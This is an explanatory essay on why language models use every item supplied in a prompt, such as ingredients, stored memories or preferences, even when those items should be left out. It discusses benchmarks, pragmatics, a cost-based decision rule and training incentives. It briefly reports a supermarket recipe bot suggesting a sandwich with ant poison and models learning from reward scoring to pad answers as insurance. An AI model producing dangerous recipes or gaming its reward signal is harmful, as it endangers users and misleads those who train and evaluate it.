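# Why language models use every item they are given, including items they could leave out

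## What does it mean to treat every supplied item as mandatory?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, base their answers on the text in the prompt. That text often contains more than the answer needs, such as a list of ingredients, a page of background about the user, or notes saved from earlier conversations. Models frequently use all of it, including the parts they could have left out.

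Suppose a user writes, "I have these twelve things in the fridge, what can I make for dinner?" and adds that the chicken and the spinach won't last past tonight. The twelve things are chicken thighs, spinach, mushrooms, an onion, cream, parmesan, eggs, carrots, yoghurt, strawberry jam, gherkins and orange juice. The model proposes chicken in an orange and strawberry glaze, on creamed spinach with mushrooms and carrots, under a fried egg and parmesan, with an onion, gherkin and yoghurt relish on the side. The dish uses all twelve items, though the user didn't ask for that and only the chicken and spinach needed to be used tonight.

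The user required only the chicken and the spinach. Mushrooms, onion, cream, parmesan, eggs, carrots and yoghurt could each improve a chicken dinner, but none of them is necessary. The jam, gherkins and juice are irrelevant to the meal and were listed only because they were in the fridge. This grouping takes some judgment, since a cook who likes orange sauce would count the juice as a possible improvement. A better answer would be to brown the chicken, soften the onion and mushrooms in the same pan, stir in the cream, wilt the spinach into it and finish with parmesan. That uses six ingredients and leaves the other six for later meals.

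A New Zealand supermarket chain's recipe bot came close to treating every supplied item as mandatory. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* page (2023) introduced it as a web tool that turned leftovers into recipes. According to Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023), the bot used only what customers typed in, though PAK'nSAVE described it as adding a few pantry staples. It suggested an "oreo vegetable stir-fry" early on, which FlowingData's *Supermarket provides AI-driven meal planner and is disappointed by the internet* (2023) quotes from The Guardian. When customers entered things that were not food, it gave them recipes for those too, including a sandwich with ant poison. The example is old and slightly unfair, since a tool for using up leftovers has more reason than a general assistant to use whatever people enter.

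A *supplied item* is anything the user or the system puts in the prompt that could appear in the output or shape it, such as an ingredient, a fact, an instruction or a stored memory. A *requirement* is a supplied item that the output must use or satisfy to be correct. An *option* is one that the model may use or drop, whichever makes the output better. *Over-inclusion* means using an optional or irrelevant item when leaving it out would have served the request better, and *omission* means leaving out a requirement. In the fridge example, putting jam in the glaze is over-inclusion, but putting mushrooms in the creamy chicken is not, even though they are optional. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, gives another example of over-inclusion, in which a user asks about buying a car and gets a lecture on focusing on an upcoming presentation because the assistant has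 the user's schedule.

### Measuring the two errors

A simple measure of over-inclusion is the share of droppable items (options and irrelevant items) that the answer uses. The matching measure of omission is the share of required items that the answer leaves out. The fridge list has ten droppable items and two required ones.

| Dinner | Droppable items used | Required items missed |
|---|---|---|
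| Everything on the list | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Creamy chicken with spinach, mushrooms, onion and parmesan | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Omelette with mushrooms, onion and parmesan | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

A model that always includes every item, whatever the list contains, never misses a required one, so its omission score is perfect. It also uses every item it could have left out, so its over-inclusion score is the worst possible. A test that counts only omissions would rank this model first.

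The 40% for the creamy chicken is not an error rate, since plain chicken with plain spinach would score zero on both measures and make a duller dinner. A stricter count would include only the droppable items that made the answer worse. By that standard, the twelve-ingredient dish has about six faults (eggs, carrots, yoghurt, jam, gherkins, juice) and the creamy chicken has none, but someone has to judge each item.

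*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids part of this problem by testing in pairs. Each pair keeps a user's stored preference and request fixed but changes the circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. The selectivity score is the rate of use where the preference fits minus the rate of use where it doesn't. A model that always uses the preference therefore scores 0 (100 − 100), as does one that never uses it (0 − 0). Because an answer might match a preference by chance, the paper also includes a control without the stored memories. In the situations that called for setting the preference aside, the average use by six models was between 65 and 84 on a 100-point scale with the memories and between 8 and 16 without them, so most of the unwanted content came from the supplied item.

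*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores the two errors separately. Each stored fact in the test should either leave no trace in the answer (a target of 0), give it limited support (1), or decide an important part of it (2). An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, then rates how much each fact shaped the answer. Each step above the target counts as over-use and each step below as under-use, so an irrelevant fact that decides the answer adds two points of over-use. GPT-5.6-Sol had the best overall score of nine models, but it over-used at least one fact in 53% of its answers and under-used at least one in 36%. Seven of the other eight also leaned towards over-use; the exception was Qwen3-8B, a small model. The balance depends partly on the mix of targets, because a fact with a target of 2 can't be over-used and a fact with a target of 0 can't be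 under-used.

### Three causes that look the same from outside

The model may have produced the twelve-ingredient dinner because it misread an option as a requirement. *First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with hotel bookings. A user needs a room for two at no more than $300 a night and would prefer a rating of at least 8.5. The model replies that no room meets the requirements, when it should have listed the rooms that fit the price and the party, perhaps sorted by rating. The user is left with no rooms to choose from, so the misreading can do more harm here than in the dinner example.

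The model might also include the jam to be safe. On this account, it would label the jam "optional" if asked, but its training has penalized missing ingredients more than superfluous ones. Or the model may include the jam merely because the word appeared earlier in the prompt, which makes its tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*.

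The right fix depends on why the model uses every item. If it misreads optional items as required, clearer labels should help. If it includes them to be safe, training needs to reward something different, or the model should at least be told plainly that it can leave items out. If simply having the words in the prompt makes the model more likely to use them, the surest fix is probably to keep the item out of the prompt.

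*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for misreading. Models were shown a query and one stored preference and asked whether the answer should ignore the preference, use it as support or let it dominate. Those labels correspond fairly well to irrelevant item, option and requirement. When the correct label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, while the four models chose it between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they only had to pick a label and not write an answer. However, the models tested were GPT-5 and older systems.

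Newer models are better at recognizing when a preference doesn't apply, but they often still use it when they write their own answers. Lu and colleagues tested every pair of situations in both multiple-choice and written formats. In multiple choice, seven of their eight models picked the preference-following reply in only 12% to 23% of the situations where it was wrong, while Grok 4.6 did so in 57%. When the models wrote their own answers, all eight used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. The range was nearly the same for pairs where the model had chosen correctly in both situations in multiple choice.

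In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with only enough credit for the self-serve urn. When given four replies to choose from, Claude Opus 5 chose the one suggesting the house drip. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

That gap means misreading is only part of the explanation, at least for current models, but it doesn't show what the rest is. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a retrieved preference as a requirement when writing and use their reasoning to work out how to preserve it. They also point out that the multiple-choice format offers dropping the preference as an option, while open-ended writing does not. Their scoring excludes answers that offer both a preference-based and a generic suggestion without committing to either. That makes sense for their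 purpose, but such answers are about the closest thing in the data to insurance, which nobody appears to have tested directly.

One result also hints that the words in a supplied item are not the only reason a model uses it. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long real-world conversations, replies to questions that needed no memory drew on the supplied context 50.8% of the time. Putting the same context under the heading "retrieved memories" raised that to 60.8%. The conversation turns were unchanged, so the increase must come from what the heading implied about them. The effect isn't general, since the same heading made no clear difference when placed over a window of the most recent turns.

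### How training could produce the habit

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, including thousands of recipes. The ingredient list in a published recipe matches the method because the writer has already left out anything the dish didn't need. Few of these recipes therefore give a list from which the cook is supposed to choose. This is a plausible but so far unconfirmed source of the model's habit of using every item.

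In the next stage, *instruction tuning*, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing the text.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Asking a person about every practice answer would take too long, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers by predicting those choices. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, including kinds that nobody meant to encourage. If raters marked down dinners that skipped an ingredient but not the one with the strange glaze, the model would learn to include every ingredient as insurance, as described above. Ju and colleagues argue that instruction tuning and RLHF improve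 compliance in general but give little guidance on which requests take priority.

A reward model could in principle learn instead that supplied items are optional. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies human preferences about how assistants use memory, and generates answers at three degrees of personalization. The prompt for the most conservative degree includes a warning against mentioning a memory merely because it is on the list.

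LLM judges increasingly compare and grade responses, often using a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt. The judge checks each criterion separately and adds the results into a score. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) specify 7 to 20 criteria per question. Essential criteria have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and pitfalls −1 or −2.

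A short rubric for the fridge question might give 5 points for using the chicken, 5 for using the spinach, 3 for cooking times and 1 for a side dish, and take off 2 for jam in a savoury sauce. Suppose both dinners come with cooking times. The twelve-ingredient dish, which has its relish on the side, gets 12, and the creamy chicken without a side gets 13. Without the jam penalty, the twelve-ingredient dish would win 14 to 13. Rubric writers can only include such a penalty if they foresee the mistake, and in the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, 90.2% of the weight goes to things an answer should contain.

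Length alone does not seem to raise an answer's score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answer sets averaging about 230 and 520 characters, and its six judges gave them nearly the same mean score (0.875 and 0.868). Scores varied with the criteria an answer covered.

### A behaviour without a settled name

Research on the behaviour is scattered, partly because each field has its own word for it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls it over-personalization, Feng and colleagues call it irrational personalization, Cao and colleagues call it over-use, and *RealCompanion* calls it misapplication. Planning researchers distinguish hard constraints, which a plan must never violate, from soft ones, which express preferences, as *U-Define* (2026) does. In mathematical optimization, *OptArgus* (2026) lists an error called "Turning a Preference into a Hard Constraint".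 For example, a user asks for workloads to be as balanced as possible, and the model writes code that forces them to be exactly equal, which sometimes leaves no solution.

These names differ in scope. Hu and colleagues define over-personalization to include flattering the user's beliefs and giving near-identical replies to different questions. Only about a quarter of their 1,700 test items concern personal details that the question did not call for, so an overall score on their benchmark is a fairly poor measure of over-inclusion.

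Most of the other evidence comes from tests built for other purposes. Feng and colleagues note that earlier memory benchmarks tended to assume that a stored preference should dominate the answer, which makes dropping it an error by definition. The published task closest to the fridge question, a recipe test in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024), also treats omission as an error. It gives a model a list of ingredients that could plausibly go together and passes the recipe only if every one of them appears. Under that rule, the twelve-ingredient dinner would pass and the six-ingredient one would fail. Even so, the models did worse as the lists grew longer, because they left ingredients out.

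## When is a supplied item a requirement, and when may it be left out?

People rarely say which of the items they supply must be used. The user with the full fridge didn't mark two ingredients as required and ten as optional, but a human cook would work that out from the wording, the reason for asking and the knowledge that jam would spoil a cream sauce.

### What a mention implies

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how listeners do this. His cooperative principle is roughly that people expect each other to contribute whatever the conversation's purpose calls for at that point. Under it he listed several maxims, which Davies (2000) quotes from his 1975 text. The maxim of quantity has two parts: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". The others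 concern truthfulness and clarity.

In an example from Davies, one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. Taken literally, the reply isn't about milk, but the listener assumes it is relevant and concludes that the milk has run out and more is on the way. Such a conclusion is a conversational implicature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains as something a hearer works out from how a speaker said something rather than from what they said.

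The maxims give the model both a reason to use the jam in the fridge and a reason to leave it out. If the user mentions only what is necessary and relevant, then the jam must matter. But the same maxims apply to the model's answer, which should contain nothing that the dinner doesn't need.

An item can be relevant to a request without belonging in the answer. A user who asks what to make for dinner may list everything in her fridge, including jam, because a complete list shows both what she has and what she lacks, such as rice or garlic. She has a good reason to mention the jam, but she doesn't necessarily want to eat it tonight.

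In many cases, the wording settles whether an item is required. "Use these twelve things" is an instruction, so all twelve are requirements. The user is responsible if the dinner is strange, though a good cook might suggest saving the jam for breakfast. "I have these twelve things, what can I make?" reports what is available and asks for ideas. This limits what the model can sensibly propose, since a salmon recipe would be useless if the user has no salmon, but it gives little indication of how many of the twelve the dinner should contain.

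"Here is some background" is the weakest of the three as a request to include anything, but background can still determine what a correct answer looks like. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its general guide for developers who write prompts for Claude, advises a developer who wants no ellipses to explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Every sentence of the answer then has to suit the engine, though none should mention it. A page of personal background may contain one or two facts of this kind among many that should have no effect on the answer.

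A speaker can also cancel an implicature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a speaker whose words suggest some doubt about whether a thing is red can add that they didn't mean to imply any. Similarly, a user who lists what is in their fridge can add "no need to use everything", which removes most of the ambiguity.

This account doesn't fit stored memories well. Inferring that an item matters because a speaker mentioned it assumes that the speaker chose to mention it in this conversation, but software usually adds stored memories to the prompt. In *RealCompanion*, the heading "retrieved memories" increased the use of context, perhaps because it suggests that the items were selected for this question.

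### A rule for doubtful items

Some items remain doubtful after all this, and then the sensible choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an item is a requirement, *w* the cost of omitting it if it is, and *c* the cost of including it if it isn't. Leaving the item out has an expected cost of p·w. Including it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c. The model should therefore include the item when

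p·w > (1 − p)·c

or, rearranged, when p > c / (w + c). This is an illustration of the trade-off and not a description of what models compute. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a client asks for a draft supply contract and mentions in the notes that the other side "brought up a cap on liability". The client may want the cap, or may just be recording what was said in the meeting. A missing cap could be ruinous if a shipment goes wrong, while an unnecessary one adds a paragraph and a few minutes of negotiation. The strawberry jam is the reverse case, because the user almost certainly doesn't require it, would barely mind if it were left out and would notice if it were included.

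| Item | p | w | c | Expected cost of leaving it out | Expected cost of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Strawberry jam | 0.02 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.94 |
| Exclusivity clause | 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The cap belongs in the draft even though the client probably didn't ask for it. It would belong there if the chance that the client asked for it were anything above about 2%. For the jam, that chance would have to be above 37.5%.

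Including a legal clause can also do serious harm. The exclusivity clause in the last row would bind the client to a single supplier. The rule favours including it because that gives a loss of 40, compared with 50 for leaving it out, but both losses are very high. If asking the client gives a loss of 5, the model should ask. It should not ask about the jam, because even a question with a loss of 0.5 is worse than leaving the jam out, which has a loss of 0.1.

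Developers describe much the same policy. OpenAI's guide to its current model family, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells the model to settle routine questions itself and to ask the user only if the answer would substantially change what it produces.

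How much an omission matters also depends on how easily the user can fix it. In a chat, the user can reply "you forgot the spinach" and get a new recipe. The user can't fix a contract this way once both sides have signed it. The model can make an omission easier to fix by saying what it left out, as in "I've saved the jam and gherkins for another day."

*c* is negative for an item that would improve the answer. For example, the user doesn't require the mushrooms in the creamy chicken, but the dinner is better with them, so they go in however small *p* is.

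A more serious weakness of the rule is that it considers one item at a time. Suppose each of ten doubtful ingredients has a 10% chance of being required, and omitting a required one does 5 units of harm. Leaving out any one of them then does an expected 0.5 units of harm. Suppose also that including the first unneeded ingredient does 0.1 units of harm, the second 0.2, and so on, because each odd addition spoils a dish more than the one before. After multiplying by the 90% chance that the ingredient wasn't required, the expected harm is 0.45 for the fifth addition and 0.54 for the sixth, so it is worth including five of the ingredients but not a sixth.

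Stopping at five ingredients avoids an expected loss of 2.5 from omissions and adds 1.35 in clutter, a net gain of 1.15. Using all ten avoids a loss of 5 and adds 4.95 in clutter, a net gain of 0.05. If a model evaluated each ingredient as though it were the only addition, each would seem reasonable to include, so the model would use all ten and lose nearly all of the net gain.

The possible causes of over-inclusion correspond to different failures of this rule. A model that misreads an option as a requirement has set *p* too high. A model that includes things to be safe may estimate *p* well, but its training may have made *w* too large or *c* too small. If the training reward gives credit for every point covered and never deducts for excess, *c* is near zero, and the model includes anything with the slightest chance of being required. Contextual entrainment doesn't involve weighing these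 quantities.

Prompts can have the same effect as training. Anthropic's general guide warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes Claude Opus 4.6 use tools such as web search too often. Developers wrote instructions like that for earlier models, which used tools too little. Anthropic also advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". Tools differ from ingredients, but the mechanism seems similar, in that wording that once prevented omissions causes overuse in a model that follows it more closely.

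### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the user's intention should determine whether a supplied item is required. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI writes that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. It calls this faithfulness to human intent, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. On that view, "use these" should carry far more weight than "I have these", though even an instruction is only a signal of the user's intention.

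The update also adds a subsection on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. If a stored note is evidence about what the user wants, the model can consult it, find it irrelevant to the question and leave it out of the answer.

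This is an aim, and OpenAI says that current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. It is also unclear how much the text will help. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. For the fridge, the equivalent would be an example about the jam when the doubtful ingredient is the orange juice.

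In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who read the fridge request too literally would ignore the remark about the spinach because it is phrased as a fact, not an instruction, and someone who read it too liberally would treat the list of ingredients as an order to use them all.

### The move towards literal reading

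The companies' prompting guides for developers describe how models came to read prompts more literally over 2025 and the first half of 2026.

In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations, so customers who liked the way older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. In the guide's example, a developer who wants a rich analytics dashboard should add "Include as many relevant features and interactions as possible" to the request. Anthropic also warned that these models attend to the details of examples in the prompt, so a developer should check that the examples show only behaviour worth copying.

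Claude Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026. *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's migration guide, which says the model "takes the instructions literally" and "will not silently generalize". Huryn reports that the model got better at coding and structured work but worse at following instructions when the prompt was vague. According to i-SCOOP, a trade site, Opus 4.7 treats "consider" as optional and "must" as binding. The fridge user would need that distinction, but i-SCOOP is giving advice, and experiments on must-haves and nice-to-haves are better evidence of whether models keep to it.

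Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* repeats the point about generalizing and adds that the model doesn't infer requests the user didn't make. This tendency is strongest at lower levels of effort, the setting that controls how much work the model puts into an answer. OpenAI moved in a similar direction, describing GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in a "literal and thorough manner", which is slightly worrying for anyone who supplies a long list of items.

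Literal reading is useful mainly because it gives users control. A company that runs the same prompt a million times wants the same kind of result each time, and a model that infers unstated wishes will sometimes infer different ones. Anthropic cites precision and predictability as the benefits, and recommends literal reading for carefully tuned prompts and for extracting data into a fixed format. A user can also correct a literal model by rewording the prompt, but a model that infers wishes is harder to correct because the user may not know what it inferred.

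Models can miss intent that the user didn't put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of an ordinary implicature is "Could you close the door?", to which people respond by closing the door. In programming, according to Anthropic, a user who asks Claude "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they wanted Claude to make the changes. OpenAI gives developers a paragraph to paste into their prompts for GPT-6 that tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "I want to..." as requests for action.

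The problem is more serious in code review. If a developer tells Opus 4.8 to "only report high-severity issues", the model may investigate just as thoroughly as before, find the lesser bugs and then leave them out of its report. The share of real bugs that reach the developer can fall, although the model has become better at finding them. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue with a severity rating, then filtering the list in a second step. Unlike the dinner recipe, this process removes unneeded items before anyone reads them, so including them does little harm and *c* in the rule above is small.

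The newest guides describe more mixed behavior. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 5 may follow "be conservative" literally and report less, but that it can also add steps nobody requested. So the same model can interpret parts of a prompt either too literally or too loosely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to include the reason for a request, because the model then connects the task to the relevant information instead of having to infer the purpose. To keep answers short, the guide suggests the instruction "drop details that don't change what the reader would do next", which is also a decent test for deciding which details to use from a page of personal background.

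OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors but can be more sensitive to information in its context. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a loaded file can make the model pause and stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking such files and stating that the user's instructions come first. The result here is unfinished work, but the error is related to over-inclusion because the model gives weight to a stray instruction that the user may not know is there.

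Another remedy is to supply fewer items. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because the extra instructions can add noise and lead to "overly mechanical answers".

### Does literal reading cause over-inclusion?

A literal reading of the fridge request should instead lead a model to leave items out. "I have these twelve things" is a statement of fact, so a reader who stuck to the words wouldn't have to use the jam, or even the spinach, since the user only said that it won't last past tonight. A mushroom omelette would answer the literal question, and the chicken and spinach would go to waste. A literal reading also leads to omission in the code-review case.

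A model that suggests the twelve-ingredient dinner reads too much into the prompt, because the user didn't say she wanted every ingredient used. If Opus 4.8 doesn't infer requests that the user didn't make, it should over-include less than older models when the prompt only lists what is available. Anthropic's guide gives no figures on this.

Literal reading does lead to over-inclusion in two situations. The simpler one is careless wording, where someone writes "use these" but means "choose from these". The other involves stored preferences, which people tend to phrase more broadly than they mean. Most people would understand the coffee drinker's "only" in Lu and colleagues' test as "whenever I have the choice". Read literally, it makes no exception for a day when the urn is all the user can afford, which may be why Claude Opus 5 sent the user elsewhere. That explanation is uncertain, since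 the same model chose correctly in the multiple-choice version.

Reading a prompt literally also can't settle what to do about things it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that in those cases Claude has to decide based on its best guess of what the user wants. "I have these" doesn't specify how many of the twelve items to use, so a model that reads it literally still has to guess whether to include the gherkins.

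## What do models do with lists of ingredients, words and objects?

For about a decade, researchers have been giving language models lists to turn into recipes, sentences and stories. In most of these tasks, the correct answer uses the whole list, so leaving out an item can only lower a model's score. The tasks are therefore of limited use for studying over-inclusion, although lists ought to be the best place to look for it.

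### Lists copied from finished recipes

Training a model to write recipes from ingredients requires many ingredient lists, each paired with a matching recipe. The easiest way to get these pairs is to start with finished recipes and copy out their ingredients. RecipeNLG, a collection of 2.2 million recipes from the web, includes a list made this way for every recipe, and people have since turned the collection into training data for chat models.

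In one of the resulting datasets, each request consists of the words "Include ingredients:" and four items. A typical record is based on a salad with six ingredients: broccoli, cheddar, mayonnaise, sugar, vinegar and bacon bits. The request names only the cheddar, vinegar, sugar and broccoli. The target answer, which the model learns to imitate, lists those four in the same order and leaves out the mayonnaise and bacon bits. Its instructions are to mix all the ingredients and refrigerate them for at least four hours.

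A model trained on this record learns to copy the supplied list and mix everything on it. The record for a taco pie has a different fault: its target uses an ingredient that nobody supplied. The request and the target's ingredient list name eggs, milk, sour cream and tomato, but the method begins by browning ground beef. Because the supplied items always come from the recipe itself, no record can show a user offering an item, such as strawberry jam, and the cook declining it.

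However, *ReciFine* (Ibrahim, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the cooking instructions in RecipeNLG's web recipes don't mention 47.2% of the listed ingredients. In 92% of the recipes, the instructions leave out at least one. Many of these millions of omissions probably don't mean that the cook left the ingredient unused. The broccoli salad recipe uses every ingredient without naming any, because its instruction is to mix them all. Other recipes are incomplete. The only instruction for "Summer Chicken", which has five ingredients, is to double the recipe for more chicken.

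Ibrahim and colleagues treated the mismatch as a flaw and took the ingredients from the instructions instead. With these lists, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote recipes closer to the originals, and human raters' overall score for them rose from 4.12 to 4.43 out of 5. The change also makes the pattern stricter, because every ingredient in the request now appears in the instructions. Nothing links these datasets to the training of ChatGPT or Claude, so they only illustrate how a model could pick up the habit of using every item.

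### When covering the list was the goal

Early recipe generators tended to lose track of the ingredients instead of using them all. They wrote one word at a time while carrying forward a compressed summary of the text so far. A recipe might add the onion twice and leave out the carrots. In *Globally Coherent Text Generation with Neural Checklist Models*, Kiddon, Zettlemoyer and Choi (2016) gave the network a checklist to prevent this.

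The checklist holds one number for each ingredient, which starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the recipe uses that ingredient. Before each word, the network divides its probability among an ordinary word, an ingredient it hasn't used yet and one it has. Suppose it gives an unused ingredient a probability of 0.9, and the onion gets 80% of its attention among the unused ingredients. The onion's number then rises by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When the network next looks for unused ingredients, it multiplies each one by 1 minus its number, so the onion keeps only 28% of its original weight and the network is more likely to choose the carrots.

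The checklist records each ingredient as either used or not yet used. It doesn't force the network to use any of them, but it has no way to mark an ingredient, such as jam, as unnecessary. Kiddon and colleagues also reported the share of supplied ingredients that each system used, and counted a higher share as an improvement.

Lexically constrained decoding guarantees that required words appear in the output. Text generators often use beam search, which repeatedly extends a handful of partial sentences by one word and keeps the most probable results. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, grouped the partial sentences by how many required words they already contained. If the required words are "chicken" and "jam", there are three groups, for sentences with neither word, one of them or both. A sentence moves up a group when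 it gains a required word. Only a sentence with both words can become the output, even if the model gives "jam" a very low probability.

This made sense for translation, one of the method's main uses, because a company translating its manuals wants its own product terms in every version. Later methods allowed more complicated conditions. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2021), for example, can handle "onion or leek" and "not jam". But the person writing the conditions still has to decide in advance what belongs in the text.

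CommonGen, a benchmark by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), made coverage a standard score. A model receives three to five everyday concepts and has to use them all in a sentence about an ordinary scene. Coverage is the percentage of the concepts that appear in the output, averaged over the test. Inflected forms count, so "catches" matches "catch". For the concepts dog, frisbee, catch and throw, "A dog catches a frisbee" scores 75%. One model in the paper wrote "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it", which scores 100%.

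Lin and colleagues knew that nonsense could score well on coverage, so they also compared the outputs with sentences written by people. Those sentences use all the concepts too. Much of the training data consisted of image captions and concepts taken from them, so the lists had the same origin as the recipe lists. Training on CommonGen could teach a model to combine the items more sensibly, but not to leave one out.

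Chat models have replaced most of these methods. A user can now write "use all of these words" and the model usually will, although in the 2024 recipe test described earlier, models still left out ingredients from longer lists. LLM judges also now do much of the grading, and they can check both whether an item is present and whether it fits.

### Problems with useless objects

A better test would include items that the model ought to ignore. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) does this with everyday problems that people have to solve with whatever is at hand. GPT-4 drafted each problem in three rounds, first writing a simple version, then adding a detail that ruled out the obvious solution (for example, the pool noodle is broken), and finally adding distracting objects that the solution probably wouldn't need. Human checkers sorted the 1,683 problems into 1,306 with a solution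 and 377 without one.

In one problem, a hotel guest without a microwave wants to heat leftover pizza. The room contains eight objects, including a kettle, foil, a hairdryer, an iron and some socks. GPT-4 wrapped the pizza in foil and heated it with steam from the kettle. A human participant wrapped it in foil and ironed it, which is quicker. Each solution used two of the eight objects.

Another example looks more like over-inclusion. A gardener has garlic, a spray bottle of water, dish soap, powdered eggshells, a plastic tray and some silk string, and asks only how to protect some flowers from aphids. GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water, straining it and then adding the eggshells "for extra plant health". Powdered eggshell probably does little against aphids, and it could clog the sprayer that the straining was meant to protect. Tian and colleagues present this as a success for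 GPT-4, which is fair, since the human participant had no idea how to repel aphids.

The scores don't measure how common such additions are. Human graders judged 18.9% of GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems efficient and 37.5% infeasible. An efficient answer could have no unnecessary steps, so some of the feasible but inefficient answers may have used objects they didn't need. However, the researchers analysed errors only in the infeasible answers. In a sample of 200, 42.4% of the errors involved using a tool in a way that couldn't work and 16.9% involved using tools that weren't available. Another 17.7% were wrong or unnecessary steps, which the researchers counted together.

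Tian and colleagues also tried a prompt that could plausibly reduce over-inclusion. It told the model to say what each object could do and decide whether it was useful before writing a plan. GPT-4's share of efficient solutions rose by 6.5 percentage points, or about twelve of the 180 problems. A different prompt, which told the model to check each step of a finished plan, raised the share by only 2.2 points but did more to reduce infeasible solutions. The 6.5-point gain is small, and the model is now very old, but deciding what to use before writing seems worth trying with ingredients too.

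*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the one useful object among distractors. In each of its 14,000 tasks, one object in a room is the best tool for an unusual job. The model has to name the object and the part of it to use, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. Ten models picked the right object 51% of the time on average, and both the right object and the right part 19% of the time. GPT-5.2 was close to average at 52% and 18%, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, did best at 62% and 26%.

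A model that has to name one object can't use too many, but the low scores suggest that models often can't tell which of the available objects is useful. When a model is free to use several, it might include the doubtful ones in case they are useful, though Qian and colleagues didn't test that.

When models write complete plans, the grading mostly penalizes using things that are not on the list. Qian and colleagues had an LLM judge score "proper and exclusive use of available tools" in a preliminary test on 100 MacGyver problems. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) likewise has its judge score how effectively a solution uses the available items "without assuming extra resources". Both criteria would penalize a hotel guest who heats the pizza in an oven that isn't on the list, but neither clearly penalizes one who needlessly puts the socks on first, and a judge might even give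 credit for using them.

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues' *AGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of creativity tests for language models, also includes MacGyver problems. One problem lists twelve tools and asks for a solution in as few steps as possible, which gives the model a reason to leave some unused. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first among 83 models, but the ranking averages results from 67 datasets, so it doesn't measure how many of the twelve tools the models used.

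### Stories with required elements

Story benchmarks require the model to use every item and test how well it uses them. In lechmazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, a public project on GitHub, each short story has to include ten elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. Judges score how well these fit the story. If a story mentions a brass key once and the key never matters again, the key would count as covered in CommonGen, but the story should lose points here.

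This is a better measure than coverage, but it still can't detect over-inclusion, because the task counts a story as wrong if it leaves out an assigned item such as the key. A high score means that the model can make ten assigned things seem to belong together. That skill is useful for writing novels, but it can also make a combination like orange and strawberry glaze sound deliberate.

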